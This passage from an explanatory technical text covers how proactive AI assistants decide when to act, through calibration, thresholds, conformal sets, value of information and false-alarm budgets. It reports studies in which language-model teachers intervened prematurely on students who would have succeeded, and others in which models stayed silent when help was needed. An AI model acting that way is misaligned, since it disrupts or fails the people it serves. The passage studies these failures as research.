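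The assistant acts when its stated probability is above *t*, but its gain or loss depends on the true frequency. A calibration error is therefore harmless if both are on the same side of the threshold. Suppose the assistant puts the probability of declining at 70% when it is really 50%. At either figure, a refusal is unjustified and opening the calendar is the best option. Now suppose it states 90% when the true figure is 85%. It sends a refusal that appears to be worth +0.8 but is really worth −0.8. The ECE would give the first, harmless error four times the weight of the second.

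Small errors matter only near the threshold. Large ones can cross it from further away, as the stated 0.95 did.

Even perfectly calibrated forecasts with equal resolution can differ in value. Hegeman and colleagues compare two such systems.

| | Forecasts, with share of cases | Value at *t* = 0.25 | Value at *t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0% (1/6), 50% (2/3), 100% (1/6) | 0.292 | 0.083 |
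| System B | 21% (1/2), 79% (1/2) | 0.269 | 0.144 |

With the lower threshold, System A does better because most of its cases have a forecast of 50%, which is enough to justify acting. With the higher threshold, those cases add nothing and System B does better. A designer therefore needs to know which interventions a goal predictor will support before choosing the better one. The best predictor for opening calendars, with a threshold of 10%, may not be the best for sending refusals, with a threshold of 87.5%.

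### Where miscalibration comes from

One source is a wrong assumption about how well the principal chooses. In the library example, if the assistant assumes that β is 1 but the principal's choices fit a β of 0.5, it will report 98% after two left turns when the correct figure is 88%.

No value of β will help if the principal makes a kind of mistake the model doesn't allow for. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed people animations of a character in a maze of locked doors. In one, the character wants a red gem behind two doors. It uses its key on the first door without collecting the other keys and gets stuck at the second. Participants recognised that the character wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened. The standard exponential model instead lowered the red gem's probability and raised that of a yellow gem, the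 only one the character could still reach without a key.

The standard model allows for slips in individual steps but assumes the character has worked out the whole route. Alanqary and colleagues also tested a model in which the character plans only a few steps ahead, and it recognised the red gem as the goal as readily as people did. Over all 16 animations, its probabilities correlated at 0.87 with people's judgments, the highest of any model tested. Simpler models did slightly better on the animations in which the character only made slips. A correlation with human judgment doesn't establish calibration, but in the red gem case the researchers had chosen the goal, so they knew people were right.

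This error is worst when help is most useful. For example, a principal who has just wasted a key needs someone to fetch another, but her mistake has led the assistant to look for a different goal.

**Missing goals.** Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the assistant's list, so leaving one out makes the others look more likely than they are. Earlier, the word "Unfortunately" raised the probability of declining to 72%. Suppose the list left out the principal's possible goal of sending a colleague in her place, which has a prior of 10%, taken from the 70% for attending. If she would open with "Unfortunately" 60% of the time when sending a colleague, the joint probabilities are 0.18 for declining, 0.06 for attending and 0.06 for sending a colleague. The correct probability of declining is then 0.18/0.30, or 60%.

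Omitting a possible goal from the model can even produce unwarranted certainty. In Goldman and colleagues' space station example, if the only listed reason to check the temperature is to raise it, a single glance at the thermometer is enough to conclude that the operator wants more heat. But operators also glance at their instruments when they have nothing else to do, and once the model allows for that, the same glance may provide very little evidence. CLIPS could avoid the problem in its puzzles because its model included all four gems, but nobody can give an email assistant a complete list of reasons for opening a message.

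**Shifted base rates.** A classifier can be well calibrated on its training data and badly calibrated in use because the goals are more or less common there. Horvitz reports that the initial training set for LookOut had about 500 messages relevant to the calendar and 500 irrelevant ones. Suppose only 5% of a user's real mail is relevant. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 in the training set, where the two kinds were equally common. In the real inbox, the odds are

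$$4 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.21$$

which is a probability of about 17%. The 5% is an assumption, not a figure from Horvitz, and the calculation also assumes that relevant messages look the same in both settings. With the ordinary break-even probability of 0.33 from the earlier LookOut table, the assistant should leave the calendar closed at this score. It would need a score of about 0.90 to justify opening it. LookOut could also learn from watching its user at work, which would help only if those observations reflected how rare relevant messages were.

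**Probabilities from language models.** Some assistants get their probabilities directly from a language model. The model computes a probability for each *token* (a word or fragment) that it might write next. If it writes that a principal is 80% likely to decline, it generates that number as tokens too, which doesn't require checking how often such principals decline.

The MindZero and PRISM experiments suggest that this is a practical problem, but their results are about the help that followed, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration.

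CLIPS uses a language model only to score the principal's words, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose older *base models*, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, because their probabilities were less concentrated. If the probabilities linking words to commands had been too concentrated, one sentence could have outweighed everything the principal had done.

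### Recalibrating on held-out data

A designer who can't remove the causes of miscalibration can still measure it and correct the probabilities. This requires *held-out data*, which are cases with known answers that weren't used in training.

*When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) does this for a device meant to help people with tremor or ataxia (a loss of coordination) by supporting the movements they intend and suppressing involuntary ones. A neural network uses two seconds of data on the person's gaze, hands and surroundings to predict which of 21 kinds of action, such as pouring or cutting, is about to begin.

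The network was right 40% of the time. Its ECE was 0.403, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 80%. The researchers fitted three standard corrections on one group of people and tested them on another.

| Correction | How it works | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.2% | 0.403 |
| Temperature scaling | Divides all the raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities | 40.2% | 0.071 |
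| Platt scaling | Fits an S-shaped curve to the top score | 40.4% | 0.085 |
| Isotonic regression | Fits a curve of any shape that never falls as confidence rises | 39.9% | 0.039 |

Isotonic regression had the lowest error, but Gaus and colleagues applied it only to the top guess. That is enough for a threshold rule, though an expected-value assistant would still need probabilities for the other 20 actions.

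Temperature scaling adjusts every probability with a single number. Suppose an assistant assigns probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% to the goals of declining, postponing and accepting, and the fitted temperature is 2. The corrected probabilities are 76%, 13% and 11%. This changes the split between postponing and accepting from 60:40 to 55:45, although that split may not have needed correcting.

**What the threshold guarantees.** The device acts when its corrected confidence is at least τ. If confidence and accuracy differ by no more than ε among the predictions it acts on, then

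$$\text{precision} \ge \tau - \varepsilon$$

where *precision* is the share of those predictions that are right. The proof is short. Every prediction the device acts on has a confidence of at least τ, so their average confidence is also at least τ, and their accuracy can be at most ε lower. With τ = 0.8 and ε = 0.04, at least 76% of the device's actions would rest on a correct prediction.

But ε is different from the ECE, which averages over all predictions. If only a fifth of the predictions pass the threshold and all the error is among them, an overall ECE of 0.039 means an error of 0.195 for those predictions. The guarantee then falls to about 60%. To rely on the bound, a designer has to measure calibration separately for predictions above τ.

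Gaus and colleagues also use two thresholds so that the device doesn't switch rapidly on and off when its confidence is near τ. Help starts when confidence rises above the upper threshold and stops when it falls below the lower one. After each switch, the device ignores further changes for a short time. This device can withdraw its help, unlike the threshold helper that committed to a goal permanently.

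But the second threshold weakens the guarantee. If the device starts helping at a confidence of 0.8 and stops at 0.6, it may continue to help at 0.65. The bound for the whole period of help is therefore 0.6 − ε, and even that can fail during the pause after a switch.

Gaus and colleagues tested the complete system by replaying recordings of people working in a kitchen. With τ = 0.5, precision was 0.62 with the raw probabilities and 0.80 after temperature scaling. The paper reports a 47% relative improvement, but the increase from 0.62 to 0.80 is 29%.

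Much of the gain probably came from acting less often. The correction lowered the network's confidence, so fewer predictions passed the same threshold and the device helped less than half as much. Raising τ without changing the probabilities might have had a similar effect. Calibration, however, gives the threshold a known meaning, so the designer can compare it with a break-even probability. The replay also used the same recordings that the researchers had used to fit the temperature, although fitting just one number leaves little room for overfitting.

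Nobody wore or used the device in this test. The recordings show smooth movements, unlike those of people with tremor or ataxia, so the correction may not hold for the intended users. Gaus and colleagues suggest recalibrating for each patient.

Recalibrating for a single principal takes time. Distinguishing a true probability of 90% from one of 85%, a difference large enough to change whether a refusal is worth sending, requires roughly 200 cases with the same stated probability. Few people receive that many invitations in a year about which an assistant is equally confident. Adding data from other principals would be faster but could hide how this one differs.

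The assistant's own interventions can also contaminate the data. If it sends a refusal and the principal never corrects it, the log will record that she declined, whether or not she wanted to. A clean test needs cases where the assistant made a prediction but let her finish the reply herself.

A model can also be underconfident. Hegeman and colleagues used an image classifier that was about 94% accurate but underconfident because its training data came from people's probability judgments. Recalibration left its accuracy unchanged and moved more than 80% of its forecasts to within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%. An underconfident assistant would miss many chances to help, and these would not appear in a log of complaints about unwanted interventions.

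### Sets of possible goals

With *conformal prediction*, the assistant produces a set of goals guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, instead of a single goal with a corrected probability.

Suppose a designer has 99 held-out cases. The designer records the probability that the assistant assigned to the true goal in each case, ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest, and takes the 90th. If the 90th is 15%, the designer then forms a set for each new case, containing every goal to which the assistant assigns a probability of at least 15%. These sets will contain the true goal at least 90% of the time on average, even if the assistant's probabilities are badly calibrated. Worse probabilities generally lead to larger sets, which are less useful.

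The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, so it would not hold under a change like the one between LookOut's training messages and a real inbox. The sets also can't include a goal that is missing from the assistant's list.

In the meeting example, with the usual 60:40 split, a 15% cut-off gives these sets:

| Probability of declining | Goals in the set |
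|---|---|
| 0.05 | Postpone, accept |
| 0.50 | Decline, postpone, accept |
| 0.72 | Decline, postpone |
| 0.80 | Decline |

At 0.05, the set helps, because the calendar is useful for both of the goals that remain.

At 0.80, the set contains only declining, so an assistant that acts whenever one goal is left would send a refusal, even though its expected value is −2.4. The 90% guarantee applies to all cases together and does not mean that 90% of single-goal sets are right. The set also excludes improbable goals however much harm a mistake would do, so it leaves out the two that make a refusal dangerous. The designer could demand 99% coverage to keep improbable goals in the set more often. But many sets would then contain all three goals, and the assistant would again need their probabilities and payoffs to choose between them.

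## Why assistants intervene when they should not

When unwanted help does little harm compared with the benefit of wanted help, most of a good assistant's interventions may be unwanted. Suppose an intervention gains 3 if the principal wants it and loses 1 if she doesn't. Intervening has positive expected value whenever the probability that she wants it is above 1/4, so the assistant should intervene even in some cases where it will be wrong almost three times in four.

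The number of spurious interventions doesn't show which rule is better. On 100 occasions when an intervention has a 30% chance of being useful, an expected-value assistant intervenes every time. About 70 of its interventions are spurious and lose 1 each, but the other 30 gain 3 each, so the total is 30 × 3 − 70 × 1 = +20. A threshold assistant with τ = 0.8 never intervenes, so it makes no spurious interventions but its total is 0.

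The count is more useful when an evaluator compares it with the assistant's own probabilities. An assistant that intervenes when it is 30% confident that it should will be wrong about 70 times in 100 if its probabilities are accurate. If it is wrong 85 times, the total falls to −40, and the evidence did not support some of its interventions. Possible causes include miscalibration and checking too often.

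### Checking again and again

Consider an assistant that looks at the last minute of the principal's work, decides whether she needs help, and then forgets what it saw. If she doesn't need help, each look has a 5% chance of triggering an intervention anyway. Over 50 independent looks, the chance of at least one false trigger is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

In practice, looks are rarely independent, because a principal who seems stuck at 10:00 usually still seems stuck at 10:01. This dependence would make the true figure lower, but still well above 5% unless the looks were almost identical.

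An assistant that keeps a correct posterior doesn't have this problem, because it carries its earlier evidence forward and one odd minute has to outweigh all the ordinary ones before it. There is a provable limit on how often such an assistant can go wrong, however many times it checks.

Let $O_n$ be the odds that the principal has the goal after *n* observations, meaning the probability that she has it divided by the probability that she doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by $P(x \mid g)/P(x \mid \neg g)$ when the assistant observes *x*. If she doesn't have the goal, the average of the new odds is

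$$\sum_x P(x \mid \neg g)\; O_n\, \frac{P(x \mid g)}{P(x \mid \neg g)} = O_n \sum_x P(x \mid g) = O_n$$

When the principal doesn't have the goal, the assistant's odds that she does may rise or fall, but on average they stay the same. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *martingale*. Suppose the odds that the principal wants her calendar are 0.25, which is a probability of 20%. She pauses for a long time in 60% of cases if she wants it and 30% if she doesn't. A long pause doubles the odds to 0.5, and the absence of one lowers them to 0.143. If she doesn't want the calendar, the new odds average 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.143 = 0.25, the same as the starting odds.

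The other step is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. If a martingale can't be negative and starts at $O_0$, the chance that it ever reaches a level *u* is at most $O_0/u$. This is because, if the assistant stops as soon as the odds reach *u*, the average odds across all cases still can't exceed $O_0$. If a share *q* of cases reach *u*, they alone contribute at least *qu* to that average, so *q* is at most $O_0/u$. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) sets out both steps for statistical tests on counts.

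The posterior reaches τ when the odds reach τ/(1 − τ). With $p_0$ as the prior probability of the goal, this gives

$$P(\text{posterior ever reaches } \tau \mid \text{goal absent}) \;\le\; \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}$$

With a prior of 10% and τ = 0.8, the limit is 1/9 × 1/4, or about 2.8%, whether there are 50 checks or 5,000.

Analysts who run online experiments rely on the same result to look at the data before a trial ends. According to *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), they can check the Bayes factor, the amount by which the evidence has multiplied the prior odds, after every observation without raising the limit on false positives. The true rate is often below that limit because the odds change in jumps and tend to overshoot the threshold instead of landing on it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives the example of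 a test with a 5% limit that produces a false positive only 3.2% of the time.

A correct posterior stays calibrated however often an assistant checks it. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) describes a simulation by Rouder with 40,000 runs, each of which stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or the sample reached its maximum size. The stated odds still matched the observed ones. If an assistant has a correct posterior and acts as soon as the probability reaches 80%, it will therefore be right at least 80% of the time.

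Deciding correctly when to intervene depends on a correct posterior, which an assistant can get wrong, for example, by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose it rereads the whole session at every check and treats what it finds as new. The principal's single long pause should double the odds that she wants the calendar, raising the probability from 20% to 33%. If the assistant counts that pause five times, it multiplies the odds by 32 and raises the probability to 89%.

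The limit also covers only one question about one fixed goal. If the assistant watches 50 separate messages, each with a limit of 2.8%, the chance of a false trigger on at least one could be as high as 76%. When "goal absent" covers several other goals, the limit holds only on average across them. In the meeting example, with a 30% prior for declining and τ = 0.8, the posterior for declining reaches the threshold in at most 10.7% of cases where the principal doesn't want to decline. Principals who want to accept make up only 40% of those cases and are hurt most by a wrong refusal, and for them the figure could in principle be as high as 27%.

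The limit is loose when an unwanted intervention does little harm. Opening the calendar has a break-even probability of 10%. If the prior is 5%, the posterior may reach 10% in up to 47% of the cases where the principal has no use for a calendar. The assistant will open many unwanted calendars, but each will have been worth the risk because the posterior had reached the break-even probability.

### Choosing among noisy estimates

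Comparing many interventions can do as much damage as checking many times. Suppose an assistant considers 20 interventions, each of which would in fact lose 1. Its estimates of their values are right on average but contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Any one estimate has a 16% chance of coming out positive. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is

$$1 - 0.841^{20} \approx 97\%$$

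On average the highest estimate is about +0.87. The assistant picks that intervention, expects a gain of 0.87 and causes a loss of 1.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. Even when every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, because the highest estimate tends to include a positive error. In the paper's simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average. The effect is weaker when the options differ in value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected some of the paper's simulation results.

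Proactive assistants are especially likely to choose an action because they overestimated its value. They measure every other payoff against doing nothing, so the value of doing nothing is exactly zero, with no error. Errors in the other estimates can therefore make an intervention look worthwhile when it isn't, but they can never make doing nothing look better than it is. The chance that a harmful intervention looks worthwhile rises from 16% with one candidate to 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

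Averaging over goals doesn't remove the problem, because the expected-value rule accounts for uncertainty about which goal the principal has but treats the estimated probabilities and payoffs as correct. The threshold rule has a milder version of the same weakness, since the goal that the assistant rates most probable out of 20 is likely to be one whose probability it has overestimated.

The remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves each estimate towards the average value of similar interventions. Let *m* be that average, *s* the standard deviation of the true values around it, and σ the standard deviation of the errors. If both have a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, the corrected value of an estimate *V* is

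$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(V - m)$$

The table shows how high a raw estimate must be for the corrected value to be positive, assuming similar interventions lose 1 on average and σ is 1.

| Spread of true values (*s*) | Weight on the estimate | Estimate needed to justify acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | above 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | above 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | above 0.25 |

If interventions of this kind differ little in value, a high estimate of one's value is probably an error and the assistant should mostly ignore it, but the assistant can accept the estimate almost unchanged if they differ a lot.

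The designer needs values for *m* and *s*. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, calls Smith and Winkler's method hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate both values from the group of estimates. In the example, the 20 estimates would cluster around −1 with a spread of about 1. Because the errors alone would explain that spread, the analysis would treat the true values as nearly equal. It would pull nearly all the estimates back to −1, and the assistant would then do nothing.

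If *m*, *s* and σ are right, the assistant needs no extra penalty for having compared many options. The corrected value is already the average value of interventions with that estimate, whether the intervention was the only candidate or the best of twenty. But the formula can't correct an error that all the estimates share. If the assistant overrates every form of help by 2, all the estimates rise by 2, and so does *m*.

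### A true belief about the principal that does not matter

An assistant can infer the hidden variable correctly and still have no reason to act. Suppose it is 95% sure that its principal is wrong about where the office printer is, and there is a 2% chance that she will print anything today. Telling her has a benefit of 5 if she is wrong and needs to print, but the interruption subtracts 0.5 either way. The expected value is 0.95 × 0.02 × 5 − 0.5, or about −0.4. A threshold assistant with τ = 0.8 would tell her anyway. So would an expected-value assistant if its designer had assigned +5 to correcting a false belief without considering whether the belief made any difference.

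*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around this distinction. A robot in a simulated home watches people who may hold false beliefs or have goals they haven't mentioned. In one episode, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should stay silent while he does other things, but once he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot should fetch it from the refrigerator and hand it to him.

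The researchers' own system, MindClaw, keeps one table of where objects are and another of where each person thinks those objects are. It helps only if it judges that a mismatch between the tables is blocking what the person is trying to do.

One score is the share of episodes needing help in which the robot intervened at the right time. The other is the share of episodes needing no help in which it stayed silent throughout.

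| System | Intervened when needed | Stayed silent when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% |
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% |

The existing models rarely meddled with harmless false beliefs, mainly because they rarely did anything. OneThinker stayed silent in every episode, even when someone needed help. MindClaw intervened at the right time in about 36% of the episodes that required intervention (the abstract gives a slightly higher figure than the results table), and it completed the task in only 14% of episodes, compared with 4% for GPT-5.4. Without the table of beliefs, the completion rate fell to zero. Tracking beliefs was therefore necessary for useful help in this test, but the results provide little evidence about how to restrain an overeager assistant.

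Waiting until a false belief blocks the principal is also too strict as a general rule. It works for the apple because David can still eat it a minute later. But when the principal is packing for Thursday and her flight leaves on Wednesday, her mistake won't block her until the plane has gone. As with the oil spill in the kitchen, the assistant has to warn her while a warning can still help.

### How readily language models step in

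*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of unnecessary help. In its setup, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, plays a student solving a problem in writing. Another model plays the teacher, who has the correct solution and sees the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher either waits or sends a message. The teacher can send only one message, and the student continues from that point after reading it.

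In a second version, the Oracle condition, the teacher first reads the student's whole solution and learns whether the answer was right. It then decides whether and where it would have intervened. This condition reveals the hidden variable, which is whether the student will fail without help.

The experiment used 1,500 problems, 500 each in code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers, with four teacher models run three times each. The student solved 43% of the problems on its own.

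| | Teacher sees the reasoning as it unfolds | Teacher knows the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened | 90% | 54% |
| Average point of intervention | 18% of the way through | 56% of the way through |
| Wrong answers that became right, as a share of interventions | 25.5% | not stated |
| Right answers that became wrong, as a share of interventions | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| Net gain in right answers per intervention | 0.20 | 0.30 |

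By this measure, about three-quarters of the interventions in the first column were spurious, since they did not improve the answer. The interventions as a whole were still worthwhile, with a net gain of one right answer for every five interventions. But they do more harm than good on average if the harm from an interruption, or from losing a chance to work something out, outweighs the benefit of a fifth of a right answer.

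The timing is harder to defend. The teacher loses nothing in this game by waiting for another 50 characters, because it can still step in afterwards. Yet GPT-5.2 intervened in every debugging episode, after an average of 52 characters. In mathematics, the student would have solved 70% of the problems alone, and GPT-5.2 intervened in 95% of those. When the teachers knew the outcome, they interrupted fewer than 3% of the attempts that were going to succeed, so they could recognise when help was unnecessary once they had the evidence, but they didn't wait for it.

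Repeated checking can't explain GPT-5.2's behaviour on the code problems, since it almost always intervened at its first look. It might explain some of the interventions by DeepSeek-V3.2, which waited an average of 400 characters, or about eight looks, in mathematics. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 the code solutions 300 characters at a time, it intervened after about 300 characters. It still intervened at about its first look when the student was a stronger model, and when the prompt told it to intervene only if truly necessary, an instruction that changed its average from 50.5 characters to 51.5.

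Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to play the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers. Half saw the reasoning as it unfolded, and the other half read all of it first.

| | People, as it unfolds | Models, as it unfolds | People, after reading it all | Models, knowing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervened | 74% | 94% | 79% | 71% |
| Average point of intervention | 74% | 24% | 63% | 57% |
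| Intervened when the student would have succeeded | 37% | 72% | 40% | 0% |

People waited much longer than the models to intervene, and they revealed the full solution in 5% of their messages, compared with 14% for the models. Once they had read everything, though, people intervened more often than the models did, including on problems the student was going to solve. Some of those messages praised the student, and others pointed out a faulty step that happened not to matter. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would count all of these messages as spurious, though a real student might welcome them.

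The teachers' help didn't carry over to new problems. When the student attempted a related problem given the earlier exchange, its accuracy changed by between −4 and +4 percentage points, depending on the subject, and none of the changes was significant. This is weak evidence about human learning because the student was a language model reading a transcript, so it could not grow bored, lose confidence or practise.

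The paper's title is also too general, because in other tests models intervene too little. *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models transcripts of real speech, with 3,936 turns, and asked them to offer help or to output a label meaning that none was needed. Claude-Haiku-4.5 stayed silent on 93% of the turns that needed no help but caught only 39% of those that did. Three of the models appear in both studies, and their behaviour changes with the setting. As a teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2 intervened in at least 81% of episodes in every subject, but it caught only 32% of the needs in the transcripts. Gemini 3 Flash was the most restrained of the four teachers but one of the least restrained models in the transcript test. A model's tendency to intervene seems to depend heavily on the task and the prompt, so a designer can't infer it from someone else's benchmark.

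On turns that needed no help, Gemini 3 Flash was right 96% of the time at the start of a conversation and 73% after about 57 turns. With a constant error rate, a longer conversation would contain more false triggers in total, but the rate per turn would stay the same. The rate rose, so something about the longer transcript was making each judgement less reliable.

### Setting a budget for false alarms

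A designer who can't quantify the harm of unwanted help can instead decide how much of it the principal will tolerate. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, do this for an assistant that follows a conversation and can offer its user a hint of one to three words, such as a name she is trying to remember. At each pause, a small model called a gate produces a score, and the assistant gives a hint if the score passes a threshold. The designer sets the threshold to match a chosen *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of pauses needing no hint at which the assistant gives one anyway.

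The test data contain 28,058 pauses, of which 12% call for a hint. The table shows what different rates mean for the user of one gate. The figures marked "about" are calculated from other rates in the paper.

| False-alarm rate | Hints given | Hints at the wrong moment | Needed hints that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 3,682 | 23.5% | 84% |
| 2% | about 2,990 | about 17% | 74% |
| 1% | about 2,370 | about 10% | about 63% |

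Most pauses need no hint, so even if the assistant gives one at only 3.5% of those pauses, unwanted hints make up almost a quarter of all the hints the user receives. The average conversation in the data has about 28 pauses that need no hint, so the user gets about one unwanted hint per conversation. Lowering the 3.5% rate to 1% removes more than two-thirds of the unwanted hints and about a quarter of the useful ones.

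A budget also makes it fair to compare systems by their errors. When all six gates had a 2% false-alarm rate, the best caught 77% of the moments that needed a hint and the worst caught 55%.

Each gate needs a different threshold to meet the budget. For a rate of 2%, the threshold ranged from 0.205 to 0.725, and using one gate's threshold on another reduced the F1 score by up to 28 points. A designer who replaces the model therefore has to set the threshold again. This requires held-out data but not calibrated probabilities. It also avoids the cost estimates used by the PRISM gate, which did worse than a fixed threshold.

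Setting a budget still means weighing false alarms against missed hints, though. A designer who moves from 3.5% to 1% gives up roughly 700 needed hints to prevent roughly 620 false alarms, which makes sense only if a false alarm is at least slightly worse than a missed hint. A false alarm also counts the same against the budget whether the assistant interrupts small talk or a job interview.

A language model wrote most of the conversations and labeled which pauses needed a hint, so "wrong moment" means wrong according to that model's labels. On recordings of real meetings, a trained gate did hardly better than a simple model that used only observable features of the conversation. The human ratings can't show whether those moments were really wrong, because Talukder and Haque showed raters hints only at pauses that the data marked as needing one.

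### The lasting cost of unneeded help

An unwanted hint may do more harm later than it does at the time, if the user learns to ignore the assistant. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model this with a single number, θ, the probability that the user follows the assistant's advice. When the assistant advises her on something she would have got right alone, θ falls:

$$\theta \;\rightarrow\; \theta\,(1-\eta)$$

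When the advice saves her from a mistake, or she ignores it and makes one, θ rises:

$$\theta \;\rightarrow\; \theta + (1-\theta)\,\eta$$

The rate η sets how fast a user's engagement changes, and Steyvers and Mayer use 0.3. At that rate, a user who starts out following all advice follows only 17% of it after five redundant messages (0.7⁵). If she next meets a hard decision that she would get right 30% of the time alone, her chance with advice is 42%. It would have been 100% if the assistant had kept quiet until then.

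In one simulation, a user made 100 decisions, switching between familiar and unfamiliar tasks every 20 steps. She was always right on familiar tasks and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones. She made 85% of her decisions correctly with an assistant that always gave advice and 77% with one that never did. With an assistant that planned ahead, taking her engagement into account, and said nothing during the familiar tasks, she made 91% correctly.

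The payoff table should include this harm. In the model, advice does no immediate harm, so an assistant that considers only the current decision has a break-even probability of zero and always speaks. But if the user follows all advice now, one redundant message lowers θ by 0.3, which reduces her chance of getting the next hard decision right by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If correcting a mistake is worth 1, the break-even probability becomes 0.21 / 1.21, or about 17%. The simulation results are consistent with this rough figure. When the user made mistakes on 10% of familiar tasks, the best policy was to stay quiet during those tasks. When she made mistakes on 20%, the best policy was to give advice all the time.

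The calculation covers only one later decision, so it understates the harm when engagement recovers slowly. When η is 0.1, each redundant message does less damage but the damage lasts longer, and the assistant that always gave advice fell further behind the one that planned ahead (80.9% against 87.0%).

Steyvers and Mayer have no data from real users, and some of their assumptions, which favour restraint or help, may not hold. They assume that the advice is always correct and that the user can always tell whether she would have managed without it, which is hard to know about a decision she has already made with help. They also assume that she becomes more willing to listen after failing alone, whereas a real user might blame the assistant for its silence. The direction of the effect is plausible, and Oh and colleagues' participants did lose trust after one badly judged intervention. Measuring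 its size would require observing how often people follow an assistant's advice after it has told them something they already knew.

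## Asking, suggesting and waiting

An assistant that is unsure of its principal's goal can step in or leave her alone, but it can also ask what she wants, suggest something she is free to refuse, or wait until she has done a little more. Each of these last three options delays the commitment but has a downside, and the assistant can use the expected-value rule to compare them with the first two.

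### Two thresholds for a question

LookOut asked its user first when the probability that she wanted the calendar was moderate. To find that range, Horvitz introduces two more utilities, u(D, G) for asking a user who has the goal and u(D, ¬G) for asking one who doesn't, where D stands for dialogue. Asking is usually slightly worse than opening the calendar straight away if she wants it, because she has to answer first, but usually better if she doesn't.

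Take the ordinary utilities from the earlier LookOut table and suppose that asking is worth 0.8 if she wants the calendar and 0.65 if she doesn't. The formula for the break-even probability then gives two thresholds:

$$p^*_{\text{nothing, ask}} = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.30} \approx 0.14 \qquad p^*_{\text{ask, act}} = \frac{0.15}{0.15 + 0.10} = 0.60$$

The assistant should do nothing below 14%, ask between 14% and 60%, and open the calendar above 60%. If it couldn't ask, it should do nothing below 33% and open the calendar above that. If both utilities of asking were 0.1 lower, asking would never be the best option.

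LookOut also waited longer for an answer when the user was more likely to want the service, and longer still if it detected her saying something like "hmmm".

### What an answer is worth

Horvitz's method needs someone to supply the utilities of asking. A designer can instead calculate them from what the assistant would do after each possible answer. The *value of information* of a question is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now:

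$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Here $V(b)$ is the expected value of the best action under the posterior $b$, and $b_y$ is the posterior after the answer $y$. The assistant should ask if this value exceeds the cost of asking. (The averaging approximation described earlier never asks, because it assumes that the goal will be known at the next step anyway.)

Suppose the principal replying to the meeting invitation always answers truthfully, and that answering costs her 0.5. The assistant then sends the refusal if she wants to decline, for a gain of 4, and opens the calendar if she doesn't, for a gain of 1.8. With *p* as the probability that she wants to decline, asking is worth

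$$4p + 1.8(1-p) - 0.5 = 1.3 + 2.2p$$

| Probability of declining | Open the calendar | Send a refusal | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | **+1.70** | −26.40 | +1.41 |
| 0.50 | +0.80 | −12.00 | **+2.40** |
| 0.72 | +0.36 | −4.96 | **+2.88** |
| 0.95 | −0.10 | +2.40 | **+3.39** |
| 0.99 | −0.18 | **+3.68** | +3.48 |

Asking is best when *p* is between about 0.12 and 0.98. If the burden of answering is 3, perhaps because she is in the middle of a call, the range narrows to about 0.71 to 0.90. If the burden is above about 3.7, the assistant should never ask.

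The answer is worth most when *p* is about 0.876, where opening the calendar and sending the refusal have equal expected values. The assistant is most uncertain when *p* is about 0.34, where the entropy of the three goals peaks at 1.57 bits, but the answer is worth only 1.4 there. At 0.876 the entropy is less than half as high, yet the answer is worth 3.7. If the assistant has ruled out declining, it may still be very unsure whether she wants to postpone or accept, but asking is pointless because opening the calendar suits both. An assistant that asks whenever its uncertainty is high will therefore ask some useless questions and miss some valuable ones.

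Asking also protects against overconfidence. Suppose the assistant puts the probability of declining at 0.95 when it is really 0.80. In the earlier calculation, it sent a refusal that was really worth −2.4. If it can ask a question that lowers the result's value by 0.5, it asks, and the result is worth 3.06. The assistant then acts on the answer instead of the faulty probability, so the result is worth only 0.5 less than an assistant that knew the goal would achieve.

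The protection works only if the assistant is unsure enough to ask. If its stated confidence is 0.99, it sends the refusal without asking, and the expected loss is again 2.4. When getting an answer adds a loss of 3, the assistant doesn't ask even at a stated confidence of 0.95.

### Value of information in language-model agents

Two recent systems use this calculation to decide when a language model should ask. Both have the model assign probabilities to the possible goals and predict the user's answers, then estimate how much asking would improve the resulting action.

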